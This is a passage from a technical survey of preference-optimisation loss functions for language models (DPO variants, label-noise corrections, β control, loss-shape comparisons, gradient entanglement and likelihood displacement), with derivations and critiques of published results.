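If 20% of the labels are wrong and m is a pair's scaled margin under its correct label, the average weight is β[σ(−m) − 0.2] for DPO, β[σ(−m) − 0.32] for conservative DPO and βσ(−m) for robust DPO. DPO settles at m = 1.39, where the policy's implied preference probability is 80%, conservative DPO settles at m = 0.75, where it is 68%, and robust DPO does not settle at any finite margin.

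Robust DPO therefore keeps its signal but also keeps pushing. On a single pair, its weight never falls below βε/(1 − 2ε), and its loss has no lower bound. At ε = 0.4 the weight stays between 2β and 3β, so the loss is close to a straight line and pairs that still need training get little more weight than the rest. A mislabelled pair gets this push too, and only the correctly labelled pairs can cancel it.

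The correction also makes training noisier. Chowdhury and colleagues give the variance of the loss before division by 1 − 2ε, which simplifies to ε(1 − ε)z² for the logistic loss. The division raises the variance to 0.14z² at ε = 0.1 and 6z² at ε = 0.4. Under their theory, training with the correction therefore takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs on clean data, or 25 times as many at ε = 0.4. This result assumes that the policy's log-probabilities are linear in its parameters (up to normalisation), that the starting model's responses cover the relevant features, and that the flip rate is known.

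In practice, developers would have to tune the assumed rate. If it is δ and the true rate is ε, the average weight becomes

β[σ(−m) − (ε − δ)/(1 − 2δ)].

If the guess is too low, there is still a resting point, though it is farther away than under DPO, whereas a guess that is too high adds a constant push.

#### Tests of the two corrections

Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews positively, using 10,000 pairs that a sentiment classifier had labelled. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in score, then flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, the average sentiment score was 0.99 for robust DPO, the same as for DPO on clean labels. It was 0.90 for SLiC's hinge loss, 0.88 for DPO on the noisy labels, 0.83 for conservative DPO and 0.82 for IPO.

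That result matches the derivation. If conservative DPO also used ε = 0.4, its average weight at the reference was only 0.02β, compared with 0.1β for DPO and 0.5β for robust DPO. However, the test suits robust DPO unusually well because the flips were random, their rate was known and the task was easy enough for a perfect score. On Anthropic-HH with ε = 0.1, the methods ranked in the same order but the gaps were smaller. Robust DPO raised Llama-2-7B's win rate by 51.2% over the starting model's, DPO by 45.8% and conservative DPO by 39.2%.

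In *CompassDPO*, a different group (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the same order on safety data. They trained models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of comparisons labelled for safety, without flipping any labels, and counted how often a judge model rated the models' answers unsafe.

| Model | Robust DPO | DPO | Conservative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.1% | 11.3% | 25.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.6% | 26.6% | 37.9% |
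| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.5% | 20.6% | 31.8% |

The original labels may contain many errors, which robust DPO would correct for. But robust DPO also has the largest weight on pairs that are already well ranked, so it would move the policy furthest even if every label were right. On a task where the starting models were too permissive, moving further may have helped by itself.

### The Huber loss and TPO-H

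Xu and colleagues designed two losses from their list, both under the name targeted preference optimisation (TPO). TPO-H keeps IPO's straight-line weight near the target and caps it further away:

w = (Δ* − Δ)/δ, clipped to between −1 and 1.

This is the weight of the Huber loss, which is quadratic within δ of the target Δ* and linear beyond it. It has every property on the list except the last, because it pushes equally hard at equal distances above and below the target.

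The cap makes the resting point less sensitive to wrong labels. Suppose that the target is larger than δ. Near it, a flipped pair pulls with a weight of 1, so the pulls balance where

(1 − ε)(Δ* − Δ)/δ = ε, or Δ = Δ* − δε/(1 − ε).

With a target of 5, δ = 1 and 20% of labels flipped, TPO-H settles at 4.75 and IPO at 3. But the mislabelled pairs keep their full weight, so a policy can memorise them if it trains for long enough.

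### TPO-S and its distant target

TPO-S applies label smoothing to SimPO. It replaces z with β(m̄ − μ), where m̄ is the policy's margin per token and μ is an offset. Xu and colleagues fixed β = 0.1, μ = 0.5 and the smoothing parameter ε = 0.05 in advance, and they describe the gradient as reaching zero at a margin of about 29.

In this formula, however, the 29 is per token. Training on a pair would stop at m̄ = 0.5 + 29.4 ≈ 29.9, which is a total margin of about 6,000 for 200-token responses. Between m̄ = 0 and m̄ = 5, the weight falls only from 0.46β to 0.34β. If the code follows the formula, the policy probably never comes near the resting point, and the loss is almost a straight line.

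A sweep over ε doesn't settle the matter. The runs used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, UltraFeedback and one random seed.

| ε | Predicted Δ* | Final margin | Best preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46 | 1605 | 52% |
| 0.03 | 35 | 1264 | 52% |
| 0.05 | 29 | 832 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 22 | 455 | 49% |
| 0.2 | 14 | 341 | 51% |

More smoothing gave smaller margins, as predicted. But these margins are 21 to 36 times the predicted values, large enough that the smoothed loss should have been pushing them down. They are presumably totals over whole responses, since a margin of 832 per token is implausible. A total of 832 over 200 tokens is about 4 per token, far below the target. The paper contrasts these "finite" margins with SimPO's margin, which passed 500 and was still growing. But three of the five smoothed runs ended well above 500, and one final value per run can't show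 that growth had stopped.

The main comparison used IFEval. For the preference methods, the table gives averages and standard deviations over five training runs.

| Method | DeepSeek-R1 8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPO-S | 66.8 ± 0.3 | 61.4 ± 0.4 | 76.5 ± 0.3 |
| TPO-H | 66.4 ± 0.3 | 60.8 ± 0.3 | 76.1 ± 0.9 |
| SimPO | 66.5 ± 0.6 | 60.9 ± 0.2 | 73.9 ± 1.4 |
| DPO | 65.1 ± 0.2 | 60.6 ± 0.8 | 71.9 ± 0.6 |
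| Conservative DPO | 64.1 ± 0.7 | 59.8 ± 0.4 | 70.6 ± 0.5 |
| IPO | 64.2 ± 0.7 | 59.7 ± 0.6 | 70.3 ± 1.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 63.1 | 59.8 | 70.3 |

TPO-S has the highest average on every model, but its lead over SimPO is clear only on Ministral (p = 0.013, against 0.047 on Qwen and 0.36 on DeepSeek). The listed settings also give SimPO an offset of 1.0 instead of 0.5, so the two methods differ in more than smoothing. When the researchers repeated the experiment after a round of supervised fine-tuning and measured preference accuracy, TPO-S tied with SimPO on DeepSeek and trailed it by 0.8 points on Ministral.

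Smoothing lowered DPO's score on all three models, by 1.0 points on average. Xu and colleagues suggest that the frozen reference already limits the margins, so smoothing removes useful gradient. This contradicts their theorem that DPO's margin grows without limit despite a frozen reference. A simpler explanation is that conservative DPO measures margins over whole responses, so it can reach a target of 29 early in training and then stop. IPO's target was even closer, at 5, and neither method scored much higher than supervised fine-tuning. On this evidence, a resting point that the policy reaches can do more harm than good.

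### A loss with a minimum at 1

Tan (2025), in *A Principled Loss Function for Direct Language Model Alignment*, proposes

ℓ(z) = −z e^(−z),

under the name stable preference optimisation (SPO). The derivative is (z − 1)e^(−z), so the weight is β(1 − z)e^(−z). It is zero at z = 1, which is a relative margin of 10 at β = 0.1.

| z | −4 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, in units of β | 273 | 5.4 | 1 | 0 | −0.135 | −0.055 | −0.0004 |

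The loss has a stable resting point and pushes harder from below, but its weight is unbounded because the left side is even steeper than the exponential loss. On the right, the pull back towards the target is strongest at z = 2 and then fades. A pair that other updates have carried to z = 10 therefore stays there, with a loss almost equal to that of a pair that hasn't moved from the reference.

The steep side makes the loss sensitive to label noise. Once the policy has brought the correctly labelled pairs to the target, their gradient weight is zero, but a reversed pair sits at z = −1 with a weight of 5.4β. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the opposing gradients balance when the correct pairs are at about z = 0.52, roughly half the intended target.

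Tan's case for a finite target starts from the RLHF solution, in which a pair's best relative margin is its reward difference divided by β. The rewards are unknown, so Tan absorbs them into β, which gives every pair the same target. IPO does the same with a different loss curve. DPO has the correct finite optimum when the data include how often raters disagree, so Tan's argument doesn't show that DPO's loss contradicts its derivation.

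The full loss contains a second term of the same form, which lowers the rejected response's log-probability by 1/α and then stops. When both terms are at their minimum, the preferred response's log-probability has changed by 1/β − 1/α. With β = 0.1, it rises by 5 if α = 0.2 and falls by 10 if α = 0.05. The preferred response's log-probability therefore rises only if α is larger than β, and the paper doesn't state what values it used.

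Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback with SPO and with DPO, then had GPT-4 compare the responses. SPO beat DPO in 56.5% of comparisons for Qwen and 53.7% for Llama. The paper doesn't report error bars or the number of comparisons, and it takes about 700 comparisons to distinguish 53.7% from an even split. The paper also doesn't test the two terms separately.

### Capping the largest losses

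CompassDPO keeps the logistic loss for most pairs and uses two mechanisms to intervene on the pairs with the largest losses in each batch.

The first gives selected pairs their own amount of label smoothing. It scores each pair by the loss for the recorded label minus the loss for the opposite one. For the logistic loss this difference is −z, so the rule picks the pairs with the most negative margins. A selected pair has weight β[σ(−z) − ε], where ε can be as high as 1, which reverses the label. At z = −5, raising ε from 0 to 1 changes the weight from 0.993β to −0.007β, so reversing the label of a very badly ranked pair has almost the same effect as dropping the pair. The average ε in a batch can't exceed 0.3, and the smoothing starts only after 30% of training, once the margins are informative.

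The second mechanism pulls losses above the batch's 70th percentile part of the way down to that percentile, which is a softened form of winsorising. If the percentile and the pull's strength λ are treated as constants when computing the gradient, this multiplies each affected pair's weight by 1 − λ. It can affect up to 30% of the pairs in every batch, even if none of them is unusual.

Both mechanisms rely on z to distinguish a wrong label from a hard pair, so they share the sigmoid loss's weakness. They use z more sparingly, because the batch limits restrict how much weight they can remove. The table gives results for Pythia-2.8B after Liu and colleagues flipped some of the PKU-SafeRLHF labels. Dr.DPO is an earlier method that guards against unreliable pairs by optimising for an unfavourable reweighting of the data.

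| Method | Win rate, 0% flipped | Win rate, 30% flipped | Unsafe, 0% flipped | Unsafe, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2 | 41.8 | 57.1 | 69.1 |
| Conservative DPO | 45.3 | 42.7 | 60.3 | 71.3 |
| Robust DPO | 46.5 | 43.0 | 57.8 | 65.7 |
| Dr.DPO | 57.4 | 52.9 | 17.0 | 32.0 |
| CompassDPO | 59.9 | 55.1 | 13.0 | 22.1 |

CompassDPO's win rate was 15.7 points higher than DPO's without added flips and 13.3 points higher with 30% of labels flipped, so most of its advantage does not come from handling the added noise. DPO hardly improved on the untrained model's win rate of 40.2%, which makes it a weak baseline here. Without flips, CompassDPO beat Dr.DPO by 1.3 to 2.5 points on each of the four models tested. The unsafe rates are all multiples of about 0.125%, which suggests about 800 test prompts. With that many prompts, a win rate of 85% has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

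In the ablation, capping helped more than smoothing, and combining them worked best. Liu and colleagues explain the gains by showing that a few pairs come to supply most of DPO's gradient, while CompassDPO's gradient stays more evenly spread. However, their plots compare three epochs of DPO with one epoch of CompassDPO, and the gradient becomes more concentrated as training goes on.

### Adjusting β during training

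LSC-DPO, by Qu and colleagues, changes β instead of the loss. After each batch it compares the scaled mean margin, z = βm, with a target z* and updates

β ← β · exp[−η(βm − z*)],

where η sets the speed of adjustment. When the margins have grown too large for the target, β falls and moves the pairs back towards the steep part of the curve. The main target was z* = 0.4, at which the learning signal σ(−z) is about 0.40. Control starts once the signal has dropped below a threshold.

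For a fixed positive margin m, the update settles at β = z*/m. Each step multiplies a small error in log β by 1 − ηz*, so the process is stable if ηz* lies between 0 and 2. With z* = 0.4 and η = 0.1, an error halves in about 17 steps. In tests with the same z*, the signal fluctuated strongly at η = 5, which is on the stability boundary, and didn't settle at η = 8. If the mean margin turns negative while control is active, no positive β can reach the target, and the update keeps raising β.

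The rule keeps σ(−z) high, but the gradient weight is β times σ(−z), and β is falling. The table compares the two methods for a pair at the mean margin, starting from β = 0.01.

| Mean margin | β under LSC-DPO | Weight, LSC-DPO | Weight, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.0100 | 0.0040 | 0.0040 |
| 100 | 0.0040 | 0.0016 | 0.0027 |
| 280 | 0.0014 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 500 | 0.0008 | 0.0003 | 0.00007 |

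LSC-DPO thus has the smaller weight until DPO is quite saturated. This explains why, after control began, the average gradient norm was lower under LSC-DPO (73) than under DPO (90). AdamW largely cancels a common factor, so the more important effect of a lower β is to make the weights of different pairs more equal.

LSC-DPO also never stops increasing the margin. With β = 0.4/m, the margin equation becomes dm/dt ≈ 0.16/m, so the margin grows with the square root of time, faster than the logarithmic growth under DPO.

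Qu and colleagues fine-tuned two base models and then trained them for one epoch on UltraFeedback. The win rates are length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | DPO | Best other rival | LSC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 19.2 | 19.7 (SimPO) | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.2 | 19.4 (ε-DPO) | 22.1 |

ε-DPO is another method that adjusts β during training. To check whether any falling β would do, the researchers ran three fixed schedules with the same first and last values as LSC-DPO. These scored between 19.1 and 20.3 on Llama3-8B, so the feedback does seem to matter, although the paper doesn't report repeated training runs for this comparison.

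It is less clear that LSC-DPO outperformed DPO by preventing saturation. After control began, σ(z)σ(−z) averaged 0.237 for DPO and 0.244 for LSC-DPO, which correspond to learning signals of roughly 0.39 and 0.42. DPO therefore still had more than three quarters of its initial signal in the run where it performed worse.

LSC-DPO was less sensitive than DPO to the initial β, but still depended on it. Raising the initial β from 0.01 to 0.8 lowered LSC-DPO's win rate from 22.7% to 15.2% and DPO's from 19.2% to 6.6%. A larger initial β lets the signal drop sharply before the control can respond. Qu and colleagues therefore add up the signal lost early, relative to a reference run, and raise the target for the remaining steps to make up for it. This raised the win rate at β = 0.8 to 19.7%, but it requires doing the reference run first.

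The results may also depend on the choice of benchmark. The researchers considered Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, but its original judge model was no longer available. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, every published preference-trained model they re-tested scored below the supervised model it started from. DPO scored 16.3% and SimPO 20.1%, against 26.4% before preference training. The researchers left Arena-Hard out of their main evaluation, so the evidence for LSC-DPO's gains comes mainly from AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench and judged comparisons on Anthropic-HH.

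### The designs side by side

Weights are in units of β, except for IPO, where the unit is 1/τ, and TPO-H, where it is the cap. ε is 0.05 in the three losses that use it. The target is at z = 1 for both IPO and TPO-H, and the width δ in TPO-H is also 1 on the scale of z. The SPO row covers only its main term.

| Loss | Weight at z = 0 | Badly ranked, z = −4 | Well ranked, z = 4 | Resting point | Effect of random flips | Extra parameters |
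|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.02 | none | create a resting point | none |
| IPO | 1 | 5 | −3 | z = 1 | shrink the target by a share 2ε | none (τ replaces β) |
| Sigmoid | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.02 | none | cancel, weaker signal | none |
| Conservative DPO | 0.45 | 0.93 | −0.03 | z = 2.9 | move the resting point closer | ε |
| Robust DPO | 0.56 | 1.04 | 0.07 | none | cancel if ε is right, more variance | ε |
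| TPO-H | 1 | 1 | −1 | z = 1 | shift the target slightly | target, δ |
| TPO-S | 0.46 | 0.93 | −0.03 | about 30 per token | move the resting point closer | ε, μ |
| SPO | 1 | 273 | −0.05 | z = 1 | shrink the target sharply | α |
| CompassDPO | 0.50 | about 0 to 0.98 | 0.02 | none for most pairs | weaker, if z identifies them | five |
| LSC-DPO | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.02 | none (β keeps falling) | as in DPO at the current β | z*, η, start threshold |

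## How much does the shape of the loss matter in practice?

Papers that introduce a loss usually report that it beats DPO. When researchers tune several losses with equal care, many of these gains shrink or disappear, and other parts of the training setup matter more than the choice of loss.

### Six losses on one trade-off curve

In 2024, Tang and colleagues trained summarisation models with six losses: logistic, hinge, squared, exponential, truncated quadratic and Savage. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as a proxy for the true preferences, comparing each policy's summaries with those of a fixed opponent. For each loss they swept β, tried two learning rates and scored a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, up to 20,000.

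All six losses produced nearly the same curve of win rate against KL divergence from the starting policy. As the policy moved away from its starting point, its win rate rose, peaked and then fell, and the peaks had similar heights and came at similar KL divergences. The exponential loss did slightly better than the rest, but the difference may not be statistically significant.

The Savage loss makes this result more informative because it flattens at both large positive and large negative z. Its weight is 2βσ(z)σ(−z)², which at z = −4 is only 12% of its peak. On this task, a loss that gave little weight to badly ranked pairs could still match losses that gave them full weight.

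The best β was about 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses and about 10 for most of the others. The expansion around the reference only partly predicts this difference. The exponential loss behaved like the logistic loss, although by the ratio |ℓ″(0)/ℓ′(0)| it should pull as hard towards the reference as the squared loss. The right-hand tail predicts the difference better, since the squared and truncated quadratic losses stop widening the margin at a target and the exponential loss never does. The hinge loss also stops, and it kept the policy at an intermediate distance from the reference.

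Tang and colleagues then had a prompted PaLM-2 model compare 2,000 summaries. It too rated the losses about equal but favoured β between 0.1 and 1. Changing the judge therefore moved the best β about as much as changing the loss did.

These results show that each loss can reach the same performance at some β and some checkpoint, but not that a developer who trains with a default β for a fixed number of steps will get the same model from each.

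### Pairwise and pointwise losses

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compared eight published methods under one protocol. Every method started from the same supervised checkpoint, trained on the same pairs and had the same tuning budget of at least six values of β and four learning rates.

Two of the methods, ORPO and ASFT, needed changes first. Both score a response by its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its length-normalised probability under the policy, without a reference model. Their original versions combine supervised and preference training in one stage and have no β. Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the supervised training into a separate stage and multiplied the log-odds by β.

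The methods fall into two groups. A pairwise loss depends on the difference between the two responses' scores. A pointwise loss raises the preferred response's score and lowers the rejected one's, adjusting each according to its own value. The table gives win rates for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on Reddit summaries and for an 8-billion-parameter one, trained on UltraFeedback, on Arena-Hard.

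| Method | Group | Curve | Summaries | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | logistic | 91.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | pairwise | squared | 91.4 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | pairwise | logistic with an offset | 91.6 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | logistic | 90.2 | 20.9 |
| APO-zero | pointwise | sigmoid | 92.6 | 17.3 |
| NCA | pointwise | logistic | 91.8 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | logistic plus squared | 91.4 | 15.2 |
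| ASFT | pointwise | logistic | 87.2 | 13.5 |

Comparing DPO with IPO comes closest here to testing the curve alone. Their scores differ by 0.2 points on summaries and 0.1 on Arena-Hard. With 500 summaries, the difference between two win rates near 91% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the comparison could have missed a small advantage for either curve. The paper describes only DPO as not normalising log-probabilities by length, so the two runs may also differ in that respect.

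ORPO and ASFT have the same loss shape, a logistic curve applied to the log-odds, and differ only in that ORPO compares the two responses while ASFT treats each separately. ORPO scored 7.4 points higher on Arena-Hard.

Every pairwise method beat every pointwise one on both the 8-billion-parameter model and Mistral-7B. The reported p-value of 0.014 is the smallest possible in this test (1/70), because there are 70 ways to split eight methods into two groups of four. Results were mixed on the 3-billion-parameter model.

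When Gorbatovski and colleagues call the "scalar score" secondary, they mean the choice between log-odds and the log-ratio to the reference, not the shape of the loss. Their evidence on shape is narrower, because they tested no pairwise method whose loss flattens on both sides, as a pairwise sigmoid loss would. The only method they tested with such a loss was APO-zero, which scored highest among the pointwise methods on Arena-Hard. The split between pairwise and pointwise methods also isn't clean, because Cal-DPO combines a pairwise logistic term with two pointwise squared terms.

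Tuning changed some scores much more than the shape of the loss did. Using a tuned β raised the win rate on summaries by 43.4 points for ASFT and 7.0 points for ORPO. In a separate set of runs, moving ORPO's supervised training into its own stage raised its length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 14.8% to 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. A researcher comparing the original ORPO with DPO could have attributed the gap to the loss when it came from the training stages.

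#### Why comparing the responses might help

Gorbatovski and colleagues trace the gap to shifts that move both responses' scores together. For example, scaled scores of 3 for the preferred response and 1 for the rejected one give a margin of 2. A pairwise logistic loss uses this margin to give both responses a weight of 0.12 in opposite directions, so the average score does not change. A pointwise logistic loss gives the preferred response a weight of 0.05 and the rejected one 0.73. Training then mainly lowers the rejected score, although the ranking is already right.

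The researchers hypothesize that this correction uses capacity the model could have used for harder pairs. The gap should then appear only at intermediate difficulty, because the model has spare capacity on easy tasks and too little on very hard ones for the correction to matter. The results fit this prediction, but the researchers saw them before assigning the difficulty levels, and both extreme cases used the 3-billion-parameter model.

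In the KTO ablation described earlier, by contrast, the shape of the loss mattered more than the switch from pairs to single responses. But that ablation used one learning rate for every loss, while Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned it separately for each method, so their comparison is more reliable.

### The case for the squared loss

In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) instead found the squared loss clearly better than the logistic loss on the same summarisation task. They attribute this to the squared loss's curvature.

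Their theorem bounds the distance between the trained policy π and an ideal policy π*. Up to constants,

E[KL(π* ‖ π)] ≤ √(Cε/c).

Here ε is how far the policy's average loss exceeds the minimum, C is larger when the dataset covers π*'s responses poorly, and c measures how sharply the average loss rises as margins move away from their ideal values. If the loss is nearly flat, a policy can have almost the minimum loss and still be far from π*. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, whereas the logistic loss's curvature, σ(z)σ(−z), shrinks exponentially as z grows.

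The experiment used a T5 model with 770 million parameters, first fine-tuned on the preferred summaries and then trained for 20,000 steps with batches of 32 pairs. This training used the Adafactor optimiser with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, a small KL penalty, and β set to 0.1, 0.5 or 1. A prompted Gemini 1.0 Ultra model then compared the resulting summaries with those of the starting model.

Both losses improved the policy at a similar rate at first. The policy trained with the logistic loss peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while the one trained with the squared loss held its level to the end of training. The table gives the mean margin in the last batch and the curvature that Agarwal and colleagues report there.

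| Loss | β | Final margin | Reported curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, with reference (DPO) | 0.1 | 73.2 | 0.00066 |
| Logistic, without reference | 0.1 | 72.9 | 0.00068 |
| Squared, with reference (IPO) | 0.5 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Squared, without reference | 0.5 | 4.9 | 2.0 |

The reported curvatures are second derivatives with respect to z. Converting them to the unscaled margin, which the theorem uses, multiplies them by β². This gives about 0.0000066 and 0.5, a wider gap than between the reported values.

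However, these figures also exaggerate the problem, because they describe the curve only at the end point. The theorem requires the average loss to rise by at least (c/2) times the squared distance from the ideal margin, and the logistic loss rises considerably over a long distance. If raters split 70 to 30 on a pair, the expected loss is 0.61 at the ideal z of 0.85 and 2.20 at z = 7.3. Solving for c gives about 0.076 in units of z, more than 100 times the reported value. The constant for the squared loss is still larger, but by a factor of about 26 instead of 3,000.

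The bounds for the two losses also refer to different ideal policies. The margins of π* grow as log(p/(1 − p)) for the logistic loss and as 2p − 1 for the squared loss, where p is the share of raters who prefer the first response. Being close to the squared loss's ideal policy isn't necessarily better than being close to the logistic loss's, and Agarwal and colleagues concede that the squared loss is based on the less realistic model of preferences.

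A simpler explanation for the collapse is that the squared loss has a minimum at a finite z and the logistic loss doesn't. Label smoothing, which Agarwal and colleagues didn't test, could separate the two explanations. It adds only the linear term εz to DPO's loss, so the smoothed loss has the same curvature as DPO's at every z but has a finite minimum. If smoothed DPO stayed stable in this experiment, curvature could not explain the collapse.

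The collapse may also depend on the settings. All four runs used the same learning rate, which warmed up over the first 2,000 steps, and the logistic-loss run began to decline just as the rate reached its full value. The best β for the logistic loss was the lowest of the three tested, so an even lower value may work better. A developer who stopped training at the peak would also have avoided the collapse.

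Read this way, the three studies largely agree. The squared and logistic losses reached similar scores when researchers could choose β and the stopping point. In a long training run at a fixed learning rate, the squared loss did less damage. Its practical advantage is more in robustness than in peak quality, and is particularly useful to someone who can't run many evaluations during training.

Dropping the reference model made the squared loss perform slightly but consistently worse. With the logistic loss, the reference-free version did slightly better early on, but later differences mean little because both versions had collapsed by then.

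### Four weight curves in image generation

*Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared curves for models that generate images. These models learn to turn noise into a picture by predicting a target, such as the noise in a corrupted image. Their squared prediction error replaces the log-probability. A preferred image counts as well ranked if training has reduced the model's error more on it than on the rejected image. If z is the scaled difference between these two reductions, DPO's weight is again proportional to σ(−z).

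Li and colleagues argue that this weight fades too early for image models, which need long and steady training to refine details. Their replacement is

w = 0.5 − 0.2z, clipped to between η and 1, with η = 0.01.

The weight is linear between z = −2.5 and z = 2.5, so the loss in that range is a squared loss with its target at 2.5, much like the left half of the Huber loss in TPO-H. Past the target, a small constant gradient remains.

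The new weight is larger than DPO's weight, σ(−z), when z is between 0 and about 1.8 and again when z is above 4.6, but it is smaller in between. At z = 2.45, the new weight has fallen linearly to its floor of 0.01, while DPO's is still 0.08.

#### Checking the descriptions of the curves

In an ablation, Li and colleagues compared the line with three curves from earlier work on image models. They call all four "utility functions" and write them in terms of x, which equals −z in their training formula, so a positive x means a badly ranked pair. They rescale each curve to run from 0 to 1 between x = −5 and x = 5 and use it as the gradient weight.

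They explain the results by the slope of each curve, but in their method the curve multiplies the gradient directly, so its height matters. Slope would matter if training maximised the utility itself. The table shows both slope and height. The slopes are those of the original formulas, and the last row uses the line as the method defines it.

| Curve | Slope | Weight at z = 2 | Weight at z = 0 | Weight at z = −2 |
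|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-averse, log σ(x) | σ(−x) | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Risk-seeking, −log σ(−x) | σ(x) | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Kahneman–Tversky, σ(x) | σ(x)σ(−x) | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Linear, 0.2x + 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Li and colleagues describe the loss-averse curve as rising rapidly once x is moderately positive, but its slope falls from 0.88 at x = −2 to 0.12 at x = 2. They describe the risk-seeking curve as rising sharply only for large positive x. Its slope does increase with x, but it is already 0.5 at zero and never exceeds 1.

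The slope of the Kahneman–Tversky curve does peak at zero and fade on both sides. But when σ(x) is used as a weight, it equals DPO's σ(−z), which stays high for badly ranked pairs. All four weights fall or stay level as z rises, so none of the losses in the ablation saturates on both sides. The description of the linear curve holds only inside the clipping range, because the curve's slope is zero outside that range.

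The linear curve had the highest PickScore, an automated measure of how much people would like an image, and the Kahneman–Tversky curve came second. The two curves assign almost identical weights between z = −2 and z = 2, so any real difference between them must come mostly from values outside that range.

#### The full method and other kinds of model

In the main experiments, Linear-DPO also removes β from in front of the weight, replaces the frozen reference with a slowly updated average of the policy, and uses a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, whereas existing methods need rates as low as 10⁻⁸. Its gain over Diffusion-DPO, the usual adaptation of DPO to images, varied with the model. On one set of prompts, Linear-DPO scored 5.25 on HPSv3, another automated score, and Diffusion-DPO scored 4.38 when both were applied to Stable Diffusion 1.5. On the larger SDXL, the scores were 7.162 and 7.157.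 Diffusion-DPO is a weak baseline on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where plain supervised fine-tuning also beat it.

There is little reason to expect the same gains in language models. Li and colleagues base their argument on a contrast between image and language models, and they accept a quickly fading gradient as reasonable for text. A language model also computes a response's log-probability exactly, while the image loss uses the error at one randomly chosen noise level, so the same pair gets a different z each time it appears. A weight that changes gently with z may help average out that randomness, which DPO on text doesn't have.

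### What the weight can't change

Every loss applied to the margin gives the two responses equal and opposite weights. A different group from the one behind HyPO, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out the consequences for each response separately. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. After a small step with learning rate η and weight w,

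change in log π⁺ ≈ ηw(‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻),

change in log π⁻ ≈ ηw(g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²).

The dot product g⁺·g⁻ appears in both lines, so the change in each response's log-probability depends on the other response's gradient. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement. The margin always widens, because subtracting the second line from the first gives ηw‖g⁺ − g⁻‖². The table shows the three ways the individual log-probabilities can change, in units of ηw.

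| ‖g⁺‖ | ‖g⁻‖ | Cosine | Preferred | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | +0.40 | −0.84 | +1.24 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | −0.08 | −0.36 | +0.28 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.9 | +0.36 | +0.08 | +0.28 |

The second row shows the case described earlier, in which two similar responses both become less likely, here because the rejected one has the longer gradient. If the preferred response has the longer gradient, both become more likely. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected response had the longer gradient, which would explain why preferred responses so often lose probability. The case where both become more likely matters for safety training, because a harmful rejected response can gain probability while the margin improves.

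A different loss function changes only w, so it rescales each row of the table but keeps the signs the same, as long as w stays positive.

Over a whole run, the shape of the loss indirectly influences later gradients by changing where training takes the policy. A loss with a resting point can limit the damage, as IPO did in the Gate-DPO experiments, but it can't reverse the direction of a given step.

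Changing the direction requires treating the two responses differently. Yuan and colleagues propose dividing each gradient by its own length before subtracting. The preferred response then changes by ‖g⁺‖(1 − cos) and the rejected one by −‖g⁻‖(1 − cos), so to first order the preferred response never falls and the rejected one never rises. In the second row of the table, the changes would be +0.10 and −0.12. They also propose selecting tokens within each response, since the gradients of individual tokens can be nearly unrelated even when those of the whole responses are similar.

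Pointwise losses also give the two responses different weights, and so does adding supervised training on the preferred response. But the pointwise methods did worse in the comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues, so being able to adjust each response's probability separately doesn't guarantee a better model.

### Where the lost probability goes

When a preferred response becomes less likely, other responses must become more likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* calls it likelihood displacement when the preferred responses' average log-probability falls while the loss improves. This is harmless if the probability goes to equally good answers, such as "Yes" instead of "yes", but harmful if it goes to an answer with the opposite meaning.

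The convex losses that *Unintentional Unalignment* covers include those of DPO and IPO, and the hinge loss after a minor adjustment for its corner. To study the problem in its simplest form, the researchers trained each model with DPO on one prompt at a time, with a single token as each response, and repeated this for ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Also became more likely |
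|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

The second probability is the lowest point during training, and both are averages over the ten runs. With a single pair, there are no easy pairs to take gradient from hard ones. The researchers found similar results with IPO, so a squared loss with a finite target margin did not prevent displacement even with only one pair.

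The cause lies in how the model represents tokens. It computes a hidden vector h from the prompt and gives each token v a score W_v·h, where W_v is a vector belonging to that token. Training on a pair moves h in the direction W⁺ − W⁻, so the score of any token v changes in proportion to

w · W_v·(W⁺ − W⁻).

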